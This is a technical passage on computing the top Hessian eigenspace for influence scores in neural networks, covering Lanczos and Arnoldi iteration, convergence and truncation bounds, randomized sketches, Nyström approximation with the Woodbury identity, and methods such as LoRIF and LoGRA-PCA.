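H multiplies a vector's component along e_i by λ_i, so two multiplications by diag(10, 1, 0.1) turn equal components into components in the ratio 100 : 1 : 0.01. Growth depends only on |λ_i|, so the component for an eigenvalue of −10 would grow just as fast. Power iteration repeats these multiplications and uses only the latest vector. Lanczos can combine all the vectors so far, so it gets a more accurate estimate from the same HVPs. In the example, two HVPs give an estimate of 9.91 for the top eigenvalue with power iteration and 9.96 with Lanczos.

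Any linear combination of q₁, Hq₁, H²q₁ and so on is a polynomial in H applied to q₁. Applying the polynomial multiplies q₁'s component along each eigenvector e_i by the polynomial's value at λ_i. The polynomial isolates one eigenvector when it is large at that eigenvector's eigenvalue and small at all the others. A low-degree polynomial can do this for a well-separated eigenvalue at either end of the spectrum, but not for one closely surrounded by others.

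Lanczos first finds the eigenvalues at the two ends of the spectrum, whereas power iteration finds those with the largest absolute values. For a Hessian, both find nearly the same ones, because most eigenvalues lie near zero and the outliers lie on either side. But *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, required the largest positive eigenvalue. It used Lanczos because power iteration could have converged to a negative eigenvalue of larger magnitude.

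Damping does not change the Krylov subspace, because (H + δI)q₁ is a linear combination of Hq₁ and q₁. It raises every Ritz value by δ and leaves the Ritz vectors unchanged, so one run can be used for every choice of δ.

The speed of convergence depends on the gaps between eigenvalues. Zemke (1999) gives the classical bound for the top eigenvalue. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the two largest eigenvalues and λ_min the smallest, let φ be the angle between the start vector and e₁, and define the gap ratio γ = (λ₁ − λ₂)/(λ₂ − λ_min). After m steps,

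0 ≤ λ₁ − θ₁ ≤ (λ₁ − λ_min) · (tan φ / C_{m−1}(1 + 2γ))²

where C_{m−1} is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree m − 1. It stays between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1 and grows very quickly outside it. In the three-dimensional example γ is 10, tan φ is √2 and C₁(21) is 21, so the bound is 0.045. The actual error is 0.042.

For a network with 25 million parameters, a random start vector typically has a component of about 1/5,000 along e₁, so tan φ is about 5,000. Suppose the smallest eigenvalue is zero and we want θ₁ to be within 0.01% of λ₁. The bound guarantees this after 9 steps if λ₁ is twice λ₂, and after 71 steps if λ₁ is only 1% larger than λ₂. Outliers therefore converge quickly, while eigenvectors from a smooth power-law tail can take a long time.

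A single start vector can also miss eigenvectors. Chen proves that the Krylov subspace stops growing when its dimension reaches the number of distinct eigenvalues represented in the start vector. In the earlier example of a matrix with ten eigenvalues of 100, Lanczos stops after two steps with only one of those ten directions, but computing a score requires all ten. Exactly equal eigenvalues are unlikely in a trained network, but nearly equal ones take many steps to separate.

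### How symmetry turns Arnoldi into Lanczos

Arnoldi subtracts from each new product its components along every earlier vector, which takes 200 dot products at step 200. Lanczos subtracts only two components, one along the current vector and one along the vector before it:

Hq_j = β_{j−1}q_{j−1} + α_j q_j + β_j q_{j+1}

Here α_j is q_jᵀHq_j, and β_j is the length of the remainder that becomes q_{j+1}.

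Lanczos can skip the other components because H is symmetric. By construction, Hq_i is a combination of q₁ to q_{i+1}, so it is perpendicular to every vector after q_{i+1}. Since q_iᵀHq_j equals q_jᵀHq_i, Hq_j has no component along any vector before q_{j−1}. All the entries of T are therefore zero except those on the diagonal and immediately beside it. Without rounding errors, Lanczos and Arnoldi would give identical results for H. *Implicitly Restarted Arnoldi/Lanczos Methods for Large Scale Eigenvalue Calculations* (Sorensen, 1995) describes Arnoldi as the generalisation of Lanczos to nonsymmetric matrices.

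Arnoldi is useful even though the Hessian is symmetric, because in practice rounding errors and changing data batches make the components that Lanczos skips slightly different from zero. Arnoldi removes these components with little extra computation. At step 200, the subtractions take about 800 operations per parameter, while an HVP on 512 examples takes several thousand.

### The algorithm of Schioppa and colleagues

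Schioppa and colleagues used Arnoldi to compute influence scores for large transformers. They started from a Gaussian random vector and ran 200 steps, computing each HVP on a batch of 512 training examples, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues had used the full dataset. The smaller batches allowed Schioppa and colleagues to run more steps, for greater precision, on larger models.

After the last step, they diagonalise the 200 by 200 matrix and keep the Ritz pairs whose Ritz values are largest in absolute value, usually between 10 and 100 pairs. Their Ritz vectors become the rows of a projection matrix, which reduces any gradient to one number per pair. They do this once per model. Scoring any two examples then requires only their projected gradients and the Ritz values.

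They adjusted the procedure for a Vision Transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Fine-tuning had ended at a saddle point, and negative eigenvalues made up 7% of the total magnitude of the top 100. They therefore kept only the positive ones. They also increased the batch size to 8,192 images by summing the results from smaller batches.

Schioppa and colleagues checked the Ritz values on a network small enough to compute the Hessian H exactly, a convolutional network with about 3,000 parameters. They trained it on a tenth of MNIST for 500,000 steps, with a penalty on large weights to make H positive definite. They compared the top Ritz values with the exact eigenvalues using the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the numbers in one set have to move on average to match the other. They did the same for random projection, which restricts H to randomly chosen directions.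 Random projection needed a considerably larger dimension to recover the top eigenvalues.

Multiplying a vector in a random subspace by the Hessian H usually gives a vector that lies mostly outside the subspace, and restricting H to the subspace discards the outside part. In a Krylov subspace, this happens only with the last basis vector, because H maps each of the others to a combination of basis vectors. This comparison doesn't cover random methods that multiply their directions by H before building the subspace.

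The network's small size is less of a limitation than it seems, because the number of parameters affects Zemke's bound only through the angle of the start vector. Going from 3,000 to 300 million parameters adds about 3 steps when λ₁ is twice λ₂, and about 29 when λ₁ is 1% larger than λ₂. A more serious limitation is that the test covered only eigenvalues, which converge faster than eigenvectors. In the three-dimensional example, the top Ritz value is off by 0.4%, while the component of the Ritz vector orthogonal to the true eigenvector has 7% of the vector's length.

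They could not feasibly compute an exact Hessian for their next network, which had 800,000 parameters. Instead, they repeated the calculation with HVPs on the full dataset and retrieved mislabeled images with almost the same accuracy. They took this as evidence that 512 examples per HVP give accurate eigenvalues. The evidence is indirect because somewhat different eigenvalues could lead to similar retrieval results.

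### How many steps to run and how many pairs to keep

When the iteration stops, usually only the outermost Ritz pairs have converged, so it has to run for more steps than the number of pairs wanted. Schioppa and colleagues ran between 2 and 20 steps for every pair they kept. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) ran 500 steps and kept 100 pairs for the last layers of a ResNet-18, which have 8.9 million parameters. DEEL's *Arnoldi Influence Calculator*, which implements the method, has separate settings for the number of steps and the number of pairs. The number of steps needed depends on the gaps between eigenvalues, so no fixed ratio of steps to pairs can suit every model.

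Keeping an unconverged Ritz pair can distort the scores. In the three-dimensional example, the second Ritz vector gets a weight of 1/0.51, or about 2, in the inverse, but the two directions it mixes should have weights of 1 and 10. The distortion can be much larger when H has negative eigenvalues. If H = diag(1, −1) and the start vector is (1, 1)/√2, the first Ritz value is 0 and its weight is infinite, even though neither eigenvalue is near 0.

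The residual, ‖Hu − θu‖, is zero for an exact eigenpair, so it shows which pairs have converged. Saad (2000) gives a formula for it that needs no further HVPs, which is to multiply β_m, the length of the last remainder, by the absolute value of the last entry of y. In the example, β₂ is 0.772, so the residuals are 0.772 × 0.814 = 0.63 for the first pair and 0.772 × 0.581 = 0.45 for the second. The first is 6% of its Ritz value and the second is 89%, so only the first pair is a good approximation.

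For a symmetric matrix, at least one eigenvalue differs from θ by no more than the residual. The error is often much smaller. If every other eigenvalue is at least a distance D from θ, the error is at most the residual squared divided by D. In the example, D is 8.96, so this bound is 0.044, close to the actual error of 0.042. The sine of the angle between the estimated and true eigenvectors is at most the residual divided by D, or 0.07 in the example.

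*Learning Rate Matters* uses 100 steps and a tolerance of 0.005, but only for the largest eigenvalue. A tolerance suitable for that may be too loose for the fiftieth eigenvector, whose eigenvalue is closer to its neighbours. Mixing two eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues has little effect on a score that includes both, because their weights are almost the same and so only their span matters. The mixing does matter if the cutoff k falls between them, which is another reason to place the cutoff at a gap between eigenvalues.

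Saad warns that residuals don't always indicate the actual errors. The formula also assumes that the basis vectors are perpendicular and that every step used the same H. Computing Hu − θu directly avoids both assumptions and takes only one HVP per pair.

The flattest directions have the largest eigenvalues in H⁻¹, so Arnoldi can target them by running on H⁻¹ instead of H, but each step then requires an iterative solver. Schioppa and colleagues tried this with 50 solver iterations per step, which made it about 50 times slower, and the scores were not consistently better at finding mislabeled images.

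### Lost orthogonality and duplicate Ritz values

Lanczos relies on each new vector being perpendicular to the older ones, without checking this. Rounding leaves a tiny component along directions already found, and further multiplications by H amplify it until the iteration finds the same eigenvector again. Chen gives an example in which the three largest eigenvalues are 1000.00, 588.17 and 345.97. Without correction, Lanczos returned 1000.00 three times and 588.17 twice. The top five Ritz pairs would then cover only two distinct directions, and an influence score computed from them could count the first direction up to three times.

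Chen describes a result by the mathematician Christopher Paige that the Lanczos vectors lose orthogonality just when a Ritz value converges to an eigenvalue. *Analysis of stochastic Lanczos quadrature for spectrum approximation* (2021) adds that without isolated eigenvalues, Lanczos behaves almost as it would without rounding, provided the number of steps is much smaller than the matrix's dimension. With isolated eigenvalues, it finds them quickly and then wastes steps on duplicates of them. For influence scores, this means plain Lanczos fails soonest on Hessians with clear outliers, which are the ones best suited to low-rank methods.

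The failure is easy to miss because, as Paige points out, each vector still has a length of one to almost machine precision, even when many of the vectors have become combinations of the others. The iteration can also continue indefinitely, with β never becoming negligible. A better check is to compute the dot products between the basis vectors. Ritz values generally remain accurate while these products stay below the square root of the rounding error, which is about 0.0003 for 32-bit numbers.

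The simplest remedy for loss of orthogonality is full reorthogonalisation, which subtracts from each new vector its components along all earlier ones, as Arnoldi does. One pass can leave small errors if most of the vector cancels, so implementations often subtract twice. Selective reorthogonalisation saves work by removing only the components along Ritz vectors that have converged. Partial reorthogonalisation estimates the loss of orthogonality and corrects it only when it exceeds a threshold. For influence scores, full reorthogonalisation needs no additional memory, because mapping the Ritz vectors back to parameter space requires all the basis vectors anyway.

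Chen argues that researchers are often too wary of using plain Lanczos for matrix functions, such as computing H⁻¹q for one query, and add computationally intensive corrections they don't need. *Stability of the Lanczos Method for Matrix Function Approximation* (2017) also reports that plain Lanczos works well for matrix functions in practice. It can converge even when the computed vectors no longer span the Krylov subspace. However, the same paper notes that lost orthogonality slows convergence for eigenvectors. Skipping reorthogonalisation is therefore reasonable for a histogram or a single solve, but not for a reusable set of eigenvectors.

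Low precision makes all of this worse. bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, has a relative rounding error of up to about 0.4%, so the basis vectors lose orthogonality within a few steps. Keeping the basis vectors and dot products in 32 bits is safer, even if the model runs in 16 bits. DEEL stores the Krylov basis in 32 bits by default.

### Restarts

Storing hundreds of vectors, each with one entry per model parameter, can exhaust memory, and restarting the iteration reduces the number held at once. Schioppa and colleagues suggest, as future work, running a few steps, saving the best eigenvectors to disk and restarting from the top one, while keeping new vectors perpendicular to the saved ones. But if the top eigenvector q₁ has fully converged, Hq₁ equals λ₁q₁, so nothing remains after subtracting the component along q₁, and the iteration stops at once. Restarting from a new random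 vector works better, provided one subtracts the components along the saved eigenvectors at the start and again at every step.

Sorensen describes implicitly restarted Arnoldi, a more refined method. It builds a basis of m vectors, compresses it to the k directions that best capture the wanted eigenvectors, and extends it to m again, repeating until the k eigenpairs converge. Often m is only about 2k, but the method usually needs more HVPs in total than one long run because each compression discards some of the information in the basis.

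### When every HVP uses a different batch

Lanczos and Arnoldi assume that H stays the same between steps. If each HVP uses a new batch of training data, each step uses a slightly different Hessian. Suppose the first step of the three-dimensional example uses H and the second uses a batch whose Hessian is 1.2H. The first column of T is still 3.70 and 4.47, but the second becomes 5.36 and 8.12. T is no longer symmetric, and its largest eigenvalue is 11.3, which is between the largest eigenvalues of the two Hessians, 10 and 12.

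In larger cases, an asymmetric T can have complex eigenvalues, and its eigenvectors need not be perpendicular. DEEL's software has an option to make T symmetric before diagonalising it. This gives real eigenvalues and perpendicular eigenvectors, but doesn't remove the noise.

Arnoldi gives a convenient measure of that noise. With a fixed H, the entries of T more than one place above the diagonal would be zero apart from rounding. With changing batches, each of them equals q_iᵀ(H_j − H_i)q_j, where H_i and H_j are the Hessians of the batches used at steps i and j, so their typical size shows how much the Hessian varies between batches. Lanczos never computes these entries, so the noise goes unnoticed.

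Alternatively, one can use the same fixed sample for all HVPs, as *BSFA* does. This sample can be small. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) uses mini-batches of 128 images for a ResNet-50, and *Learning Rate Matters* found that about 500 training examples gave a stable estimate for fine-tuning, based on five random subsets of each size. A fixed sample keeps T symmetric and makes the residual test meaningful, but a small residual then shows only that u is an eigenvector of the sample's Hessian. One can compute uᵀHu on a second sample to check whether the direction matters for other data. If the result is much smaller than θ, the high curvature was partly an artifact of the first sample.

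### Accuracy when the eigenvalues decay

Even exact eigenvectors leave an error, because truncation ignores every direction outside the top eigenspace. In *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics*, Fisher, Liu and colleagues (2022) prove bounds on this error when the eigenvalues decay quickly. They assume a convex loss with a unique minimum and an invertible Hessian, as in many regression problems. Their proof doesn't cover the numerical failures above, because it also assumes that Arnoldi finds the top k eigenpairs exactly, using a number of full-dataset HVPs proportional to k.

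Their measure of error has a simple meaning for influence scores. The exact parameter change for a training gradient g is H⁻¹g, apart from its sign. Truncation changes it by some vector r, and the error is rᵀHr, which works out as

Σ_{i>k} (g·e_i)² / λ_i

This sum is the part of the example's self-influence that truncation drops. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in any influence score is at most the geometric mean of this sum for the training gradient and the query gradient.

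Fisher and colleagues prove that the self-influence lost by dropping eigenvectors is at most ‖H⁻¹g‖² times the sum of their eigenvalues. For H = diag(10, 1, 0.1) and g = (10, 1, 0.1), the vector H⁻¹g is (1, 1, 1) and the self-influence is 11.1. If we keep only the top eigenvector, the dropped eigenvalues sum to 1.1, so the bound is 3 × 1.1 = 3.3, or about 30% of the self-influence. The actual loss is 1.1, or about 10%.

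They then derive how the error depends on the rank k. Let L be an upper bound on the curvature of any example's loss, and let κ be L divided by the smallest eigenvalue of H. If the i-th eigenvalue is at most L·i^(−β), with β greater than 1, the truncation error as a share of the self-influence is at most a constant times κ/k^(β−1). Halving this bound takes twice the rank when β = 2 and four times the rank when β = 1.5. If the eigenvalues decay exponentially, as e^(−νi), the bound is a constant times κe^(−νk), which shrinks much faster as k grows.

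These rank-based bounds are of little use for choosing k, because κ is too large. With β = 2, the smallest of the p eigenvalues is at most L/p², so κ is at least p² and κ/k is at least p for every possible rank, whereas keeping no directions at all gives a relative error of only 1. The exponential bound also stays above 1 for every k below p. The polynomial result is further limited for language models because it requires β to be above 1, and the exponents Meterez and colleagues measured were below 1.

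Fisher and colleagues also compare low-rank truncation with iterative solvers. Conjugate gradient searches a Krylov subspace that starts from the gradient. Chen shows that m steps of it give the same answer as m steps of Lanczos from the same start vector with all m Ritz pairs kept. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) solves the same problem using the Hessian of one random example at a time, and SVRG adds occasional full passes over the data to reduce the noise. The table gives the number of single-example HVPs needed for an error of ε on a fixed dataset of n examples, omitting constant factors. Here Δ is the self-influence and σ² measures the noise in SGD.

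| Method | HVPs | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradient | n√κ · log(Δ/ε) | for every gradient |
| SGD | σ²/ε + κ · log(κΔ/ε) | for every gradient |
| SVRG | (n + κ) · log(κΔ/ε) | for every gradient |
| Low rank, polynomial decay | n(κΔ/ε)^(1/(β−1)) | once |
| Low rank, exponential decay | (n/ν) · log(κΔ/ε) | once |

A model trained on a finite sample also has statistical error, so a more accurate answer requires more data as well as more computation. Including both, the work for the three solvers grows roughly as 1/ε. The work for low-rank truncation grows at the same rate under exponential decay, but as ε^(−β/(β−1)) under polynomial decay. With β = 2, reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as much work with truncation, compared with about ten times for the solvers. But this comparison is for a single gradient, and low-rank methods reuse their HVPs for every later query.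 The factor n also assumes full-dataset HVPs, whereas Schioppa and colleagues used batches of 512.

The experiments favoured Arnoldi more than the theory did. Fisher and colleagues fine-tuned BART-base to answer questions and DistilGPT-2 to continue text, using training sets of different sizes. They added damping because the Hessians were not positive semidefinite. They gave each method 50 passes over the data and compared its scores with reference scores from 100 passes of SVRG on the largest training set. On question answering, Arnoldi had the smallest error for training sets of up to 200 examples and matched the other methods on larger ones. On text continuation, the errors were noisy and barely changed with sample size.

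Arnoldi had lower error on small datasets even though the reference scores came from a competing method. But the averages covered only a few examples, and the errors were absolute. Truncated scores tend to be small because they omit most directions. If the reference scores were also small, truncation could have had lower error simply because it avoided the noise in the other estimates.

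## Finding the top eigenspace with random sketches

Arnoldi computes its HVPs one after another, because each step multiplies H by the vector from the previous step, whereas a random sketch multiplies H by a whole block of random vectors at once. Schioppa and colleagues found that random projection needed a much larger dimension than Arnoldi to recover the top eigenvalues, but they projected onto the random directions without first multiplying them by H. That multiplication turns the directions towards the top eigenvectors, and a block slightly wider than k is then often enough.

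### The randomized range finder

Halko, Martinsson and Tropp (2009), in *Finding structure with randomness*, set out the standard method. For a symmetric matrix it works as follows:

1. Draw a matrix Ω of independent Gaussian random numbers, with p rows and slightly more than k columns.
2. Compute Y = HΩ, with one HVP per column.
3. Make the columns of Y perpendicular and scale them to length one. The result is Q.
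4. Compute HQ with a second round of HVPs, and form the small matrix QᵀHQ.
5. Diagonalise QᵀHQ. Each eigenvalue θ with eigenvector y gives a Ritz pair (θ, Qy). Keep the k pairs with the largest absolute values.

The first three steps are the randomized range finder. The randomized singular value decomposition (SVD) adds a step that computes the SVD of the small matrix QᵀH. An SVD describes any matrix, square or not, by perpendicular directions and the factor by which the matrix stretches each of them, called a singular value. For a symmetric matrix, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues.

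With H = diag(10, 1, 0.1) and the single column Ω = (1, 1, 1)ᵀ, Y = HΩ = (10, 1, 0.1)ᵀ. Y is already within six degrees of the top eigenvector, and if Q is Y scaled to unit length, QᵀHQ is 9.91.

If H had only k nonzero eigenvalues, every product would lie in the span of their eigenvectors, and k random products would almost certainly span the same space. In a real Hessian, the other eigenvectors also contribute to each product and move it slightly out of that space, so a few extra columns are needed to compensate. Halko and colleagues find that 5 or 10 extra Gaussian columns are usually enough and that using more than 2k columns in total rarely helps.

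A block also works when eigenvalues are repeated. In the earlier matrix with a million rows and ten eigenvalues of 100, Lanczos found only one of the ten directions from a single start vector, while fifteen random columns find all ten. Multiplying the matrix by each column gives a vector with a part of length about 316 in the span of the top ten eigenvectors and a part of length about 10 from the 999,990 eigenvalues of 0.01.

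### How much curvature the subspace misses

The usual measure of error is the largest singular value of H − QQᵀH, the part of H that Q fails to capture. No subspace of dimension k can bring it below |λ_{k+1}|, the largest discarded eigenvalue. For a block of 2k Gaussian columns, Halko and colleagues prove that the average error is at most

[1 + 4√(2p/(k − 1))]^(1/t) · |λ_{k+1}|

where t is the number of times one multiplies Ω by H before orthogonalising, an odd number in their version. Multiplying more than once is power iteration applied to a whole block. With t = 3, an eigenvalue twice as large as another counts eight times as much. For a network with 25 million parameters and k = 100, the bound gives:

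| Multiplications t | Average error, as a multiple of the largest discarded eigenvalue | HVPs, including those for QᵀHQ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 2,800 | 400 |
| 3 | at most 14 | 800 |
| 5 | at most 4.9 | 1,200 |

The first row is very pessimistic for most Hessians. The discarded eigenvectors contribute a component of length about √(Σ_{i>k} λ_i²) to each random product. If all 25 million discarded eigenvalues were equal, this length would be 5,000 times λ_{k+1}. If they follow the power law with exponent 0.96 that Meterez and colleagues measured for the Gauss-Newton matrix, it is only about 10 times λ_{k+1}.

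The eigenvectors can be inaccurate even when the approximation of H has a small error. Under the same power law, the 100th and 101st eigenvalues differ by about 1%, and a few multiplications can't separate their eigenvectors. The last Ritz vectors will therefore be mixtures of eigenvectors, as they are with Lanczos.

Power iteration also magnifies rounding errors. With t = 3 and 32-bit numbers, it loses eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are below roughly 0.4% of the largest. Orthogonalising the block after each multiplication prevents this and takes little extra time.

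A few more HVPs are enough to check the result. For each one, we draw a fresh Gaussian vector ω, compute Hω, and subtract its projection onto the subspace. With three such vectors, the error is at most eight times the length of the longest remainder, with probability at least 99.9%. The curvature along any direction perpendicular to the subspace can't exceed this error, so we can compare the error directly with the damping δ. If it isn't well below δ, we can add columns, for example by doubling the block from 32 to 64 and then 128.

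### Parallel products instead of sequential ones

The columns of HΩ don't depend on each other, so different machines can compute them in parallel. Finding 100 eigenpairs with 110 columns and t = 3 takes 440 HVPs but only four sequential rounds. The Arnoldi run of Schioppa and colleagues took 200 HVPs in 200 rounds. On a single GPU that is already fully occupied, Arnoldi would probably finish first, while on a large cluster the sketch should be much faster.

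Each round can also cover the whole dataset by multiplying each batch's Hessian by all 110 columns and adding the results to a running total. Every column is then multiplied by the same H, which avoids the asymmetric matrices that Arnoldi produces when the batch changes at every step. Four rounds take four passes over the data, whereas 200 Arnoldi steps on the full dataset would take 200.

Halko and colleagues acknowledge that Krylov methods are sometimes more accurate for the same amount of arithmetic. Lanczos combines all its products, whereas the range finder keeps only the last block. But the range finder is numerically stable without special precautions, and its guarantee doesn't depend on the gaps between eigenvalues. Block versions of Lanczos start from several random vectors and keep every block, so they combine some advantages of both.

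### The Nyström approximation

The range finder needs a second round of HVPs to compute QᵀHQ. The Nyström approximation can do without that round because it uses only Y = HΩ and the small matrix W = ΩᵀHΩ, which is just ΩᵀY:

H ≈ Y W⁻¹ Yᵀ

This formula reproduces every product already computed. Multiplying the right-hand side by Ω gives Y W⁻¹ YᵀΩ, which equals Y because YᵀΩ = W. If H has no negative eigenvalues, the approximation's curvature is never greater than that of H in any direction.

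In the three-dimensional example, Y is (10, 1, 0.1) and W is 10 + 1 + 0.1 = 11.1. The approximation YYᵀ/11.1 has one nonzero eigenvalue, YᵀY/W = 101.01/11.1 = 9.1. Its eigenvector is Y scaled to length one.

One can also use the second round of HVPs for a better Nyström approximation by replacing Ω with Q. This requires HQ and QᵀHQ, which the range finder also computes. Halko and colleagues report that this approximation is typically much more accurate than the range finder's, because HQ includes one more multiplication by H than Q does. The table compares estimates of the top eigenvalue, which is 10.

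| Method | HVPs | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nyström from Ω | 1 | 9.10 |
| Range finder | 2 | 9.91 |
| Lanczos | 2 | 9.96 |
| Nyström from Q | 2 | 9.99 |

### Inverting with the Woodbury identity

An influence score needs the inverse of the damped matrix δI + YW⁻¹Yᵀ, which still has p rows and p columns. The Woodbury identity reduces this to inverting a matrix with one row per column of Ω. To derive it, call the unknown vector x and solve

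δx + YW⁻¹Yᵀx = g

Let z = W⁻¹Yᵀx, which is a short vector. The equation then gives x = (g − Yz)/δ. Multiplying both sides by Yᵀ, and using Yᵀx = Wz, gives

(δW + YᵀY) z = Yᵀg

This is a small system. Solving it for z and substituting the result into x gives the damped inverse:

(δI + YW⁻¹Yᵀ)⁻¹ = (1/δ) [I − Y(δW + YᵀY)⁻¹Yᵀ]

The first term treats every direction as having curvature δ. The second corrects this for the directions in the sketch.

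If δ = 0.1 in the example, the small matrix δW + YᵀY is 1.11 + 101.01 = 102.12. A gradient along the second eigenvector should have a self-influence of 1/1.1 = 0.91, but the formula gives 10 × (1 − 1/102.12) = 9.9. The score is wrong because the rank-one sketch misses an eigenvalue of 1, which is ten times the damping, so the formula treats that direction as almost flat.

Even for a gradient along the top eigenvector, the sketch gives a self-influence of 0.21, while the exact value is 0.099. The sketched eigenvector is almost six degrees off, so about 1% of the gradient's squared length is orthogonal to it. That part gets a weight of 1/δ = 10, which adds about 0.1. Using the Nyström approximation from Q reduces the angle to about half a degree and gives a self-influence of 0.100.

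An angle of φ adds about sin²φ/δ to a self-influence that should be about 1/(λ_i + δ). This error is small only if φ, in radians, is well below √(δ/λ_i), which is about 0.6 degrees for a curvature of 1,000 and δ = 0.1. The sharpest directions therefore need the most accurate eigenvectors, and smaller damping makes the requirement stricter. This is a good reason to run a power iteration even when the eigenvalues already look accurate.

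### Why negative eigenvalues break the Nyström approximation

The Nyström formula divides by W, the curvature along the random directions. Positive and negative curvature can cancel in W, leaving it near zero. For H = diag(1, −1) and Ω = (1, 0.9)ᵀ, Y = HΩ = (1, −0.9)ᵀ and W = ΩᵀY = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The approximate eigenvalue is 1.81/0.19 ≈ 9.5, although the true eigenvalues are 1 and −1. With Ω = (1, 1)ᵀ, W is zero and the approximation is undefined.

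The range finder is safer because the eigenvalues of QᵀHQ always lie between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of H. In this example it gives 0.105, which is within that range but a poor estimate of either eigenvalue. A Ritz value θ near zero still has a very large inverse, so one should check the residual ‖Hu − θu‖ before using that Ritz pair.

Adding δ after the sketch doesn't help, because W has already been inverted by then. The simplest solution is to sketch the Gauss-Newton matrix instead, which Wang and colleagues use throughout their work on influence scores.

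### Hataya and Yamada's experiments

Hataya and Yamada (2023), in *Nyström Method for Accurate and Scalable Implicit Differentiation*, applied the Nyström approximation and the Woodbury identity to neural networks. Their main task was computing hypergradients, which measure how the validation loss responds to a setting of the training process, such as the strength of a penalty on large weights. The formula has the same structure as an influence score:

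hypergradient = −(validation gradient)ᵀ H⁻¹ (mixed derivative)

The mixed derivative describes how the training gradient changes with the setting. If the setting is the weight of one training example, the mixed derivative is that example's gradient, and the hypergradient is an influence score with its sign reversed.

Hataya and Yamada pick k parameters at random and compute the corresponding columns of H instead of using Gaussian vectors, so each column of Ω has a single 1 and is otherwise zero. Y then contains k columns of H, and W is the k by k block where those columns meet the matching rows. A sampled column can miss an eigenvector concentrated in a few parameters, while a Gaussian vector involves every parameter. For example, if H is diag(10, 1, 0.1), one random column finds the top eigenvector only a third of the time. In networks with ReLU activations, which output zero for negative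 inputs, columns can also be entirely zero, and the inversion then fails. Hataya and Yamada avoid this by using leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by 0.01 instead.

They prove an error bound that carries over directly to influence scores. If H has no negative eigenvalues and e is the largest singular value of H minus its Nyström approximation, the error in a score is at most

‖q‖ ‖g‖ · (1/δ) · e/(δ + e)

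For the gradient along the second eigenvector in the previous example, e is about 1.85 and the bound is 9.5, close to the actual error of 9.0. The bound is small only when e is well below δ. The justification given for ignoring negative eigenvalues is that most of them disappeared early in training in the vision models of Ghorbani and colleagues. This was not true of the language models that Meterez and colleagues studied.

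The comparisons below test the method against two iterative solvers, conjugate gradient and the Neumann series. The Neumann series approximates H⁻¹ by a sum of powers of I − αH for a small constant α. The Nyström approximation has rank 10, and each solver runs for 10 iterations.

| Measurement | Conjugate gradient | Neumann series | Nyström |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after training on 50 synthetic digit images | 17% | 47% | 49% |
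| Accuracy on new handwritten characters, one example each | 96% | 91% | 95% |
| The same with five examples each | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, largest class 200 times the smallest | 63% | 60% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10, largest class 100 times the smallest | 70% | 73% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10, largest class 50 times the smallest | 78% | 79% | 79% |
| Seconds per hypergradient | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Peak GPU memory | 2.5 GB | 2.4 GB | 8.2 GB |

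In the first task, the hypergradients adjust the synthetic images. In the CIFAR-10 tasks, they train a small network that decides how much weight each training image should get, so these tasks are the closest to influence scores. The network trained on the weighted images has about 36 million parameters, but the time and memory figures come from one with 1.5 million. On the most unbalanced data, the differences between methods are within the variation between runs. The Nyström method was about as accurate as the better solver on each task and more than twice as fast, but used over three times as much memory. A version that processes one column at a time needed only 1.9 GB but took 10.7 seconds.

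Accuracy stayed at 78% or 79% with ranks of 5, 10 and 20 and damping from 0.01 to 1, compared with 75% without reweighting. Hataya and Yamada present this as robustness and suggest that rank 5 may be enough in practice. However, five columns can't span the ten or so outlier directions expected with ten classes. A crude inverse may work for this task because an approximately correct hypergradient still improves the weights over thousands of updates, whereas no further updates correct the errors in an influence score. No later study appears to test this Nyström method directly on influence scores, so its accuracy there remains unknown.

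### LoRIF: an SVD of the training gradients

If the per-example training gradients are already on disk, finding the top eigenspace requires no HVPs. Let X be the matrix with one gradient per row. XᵀX is the sum of each gradient's outer product with itself, which LoRIF uses as its Gauss-Newton approximation. The exact Gauss-Newton matrix would need labels that come from the model's predictions, and the version with the actual training labels is usually called the empirical Fisher.

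An SVD of X gives the eigenvectors of XᵀX directly. If X stretches a direction v_i by the singular value σ_i, then v_i is an eigenvector of XᵀX with eigenvalue σ_i². LoRIF therefore never forms XᵀX. For one layer type in GPT2-small, that matrix would take more than 80 GB even after compressing the layer's input and output sides fourfold each. Instead, LoRIF runs the randomized SVD of Halko and colleagues on X, reading the gradients in batches, and keeps the top r directions for each layer. The Woodbury identity then gives

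score = (1/δ) [q·g − Σ_{i≤r} σ_i²/(σ_i² + δ) · (q·v_i)(g·v_i)]

This is the dot product of the two gradients, with the contributions from the steep directions reduced. When r = 0, it is the ordinary dot product.

Suppose the training gradients are (3, 1) and (3, −1). Then XᵀX is diag(18, 2), and the top direction is (1, 0). With δ = 2 and r = 0, the score between the query gradient (1, 1) and the training gradient (3, 1) is 2.0. Keeping the top direction reduces the score by 0.9 × 3 / 2 = 1.35, to 0.65. The exact damped score is 3/20 + 1/4 = 0.40. The remaining difference comes from the second direction, where the exact denominator is 4 and the approximate one is 2.

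LoRIF computes the eigenvectors of a compressed curvature matrix rather than those of H. Before the SVD, it reduces the dimension of each layer's gradients with random matrices chosen without regard to curvature, and stores a further low-rank approximation of each gradient to save space. It also treats the layers separately, so it ignores any curvature that links parameters in different layers.

### LoGRA-PCA: choosing directions layer by layer

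*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn et al., 2024) introduced LoGRA, which projects each layer's gradient separately on its input and output sides. The projections are either random or, in LoGRA-PCA, chosen to approximate the top eigenspace.

For one token, the gradient of a linear layer's weights is the outer product of the layer's input and the loss gradient at its output. K-FAC uses this structure to build two small matrices from averages. C_F is the average outer product of the inputs with themselves, and C_B is the same average for the output gradients. Each eigenvector of the approximate curvature combines one eigenvector from each matrix, and its eigenvalue is the product of theirs. LoGRA-PCA uses the top eigenvectors of C_F for the input projection and those of C_B for the output projection.

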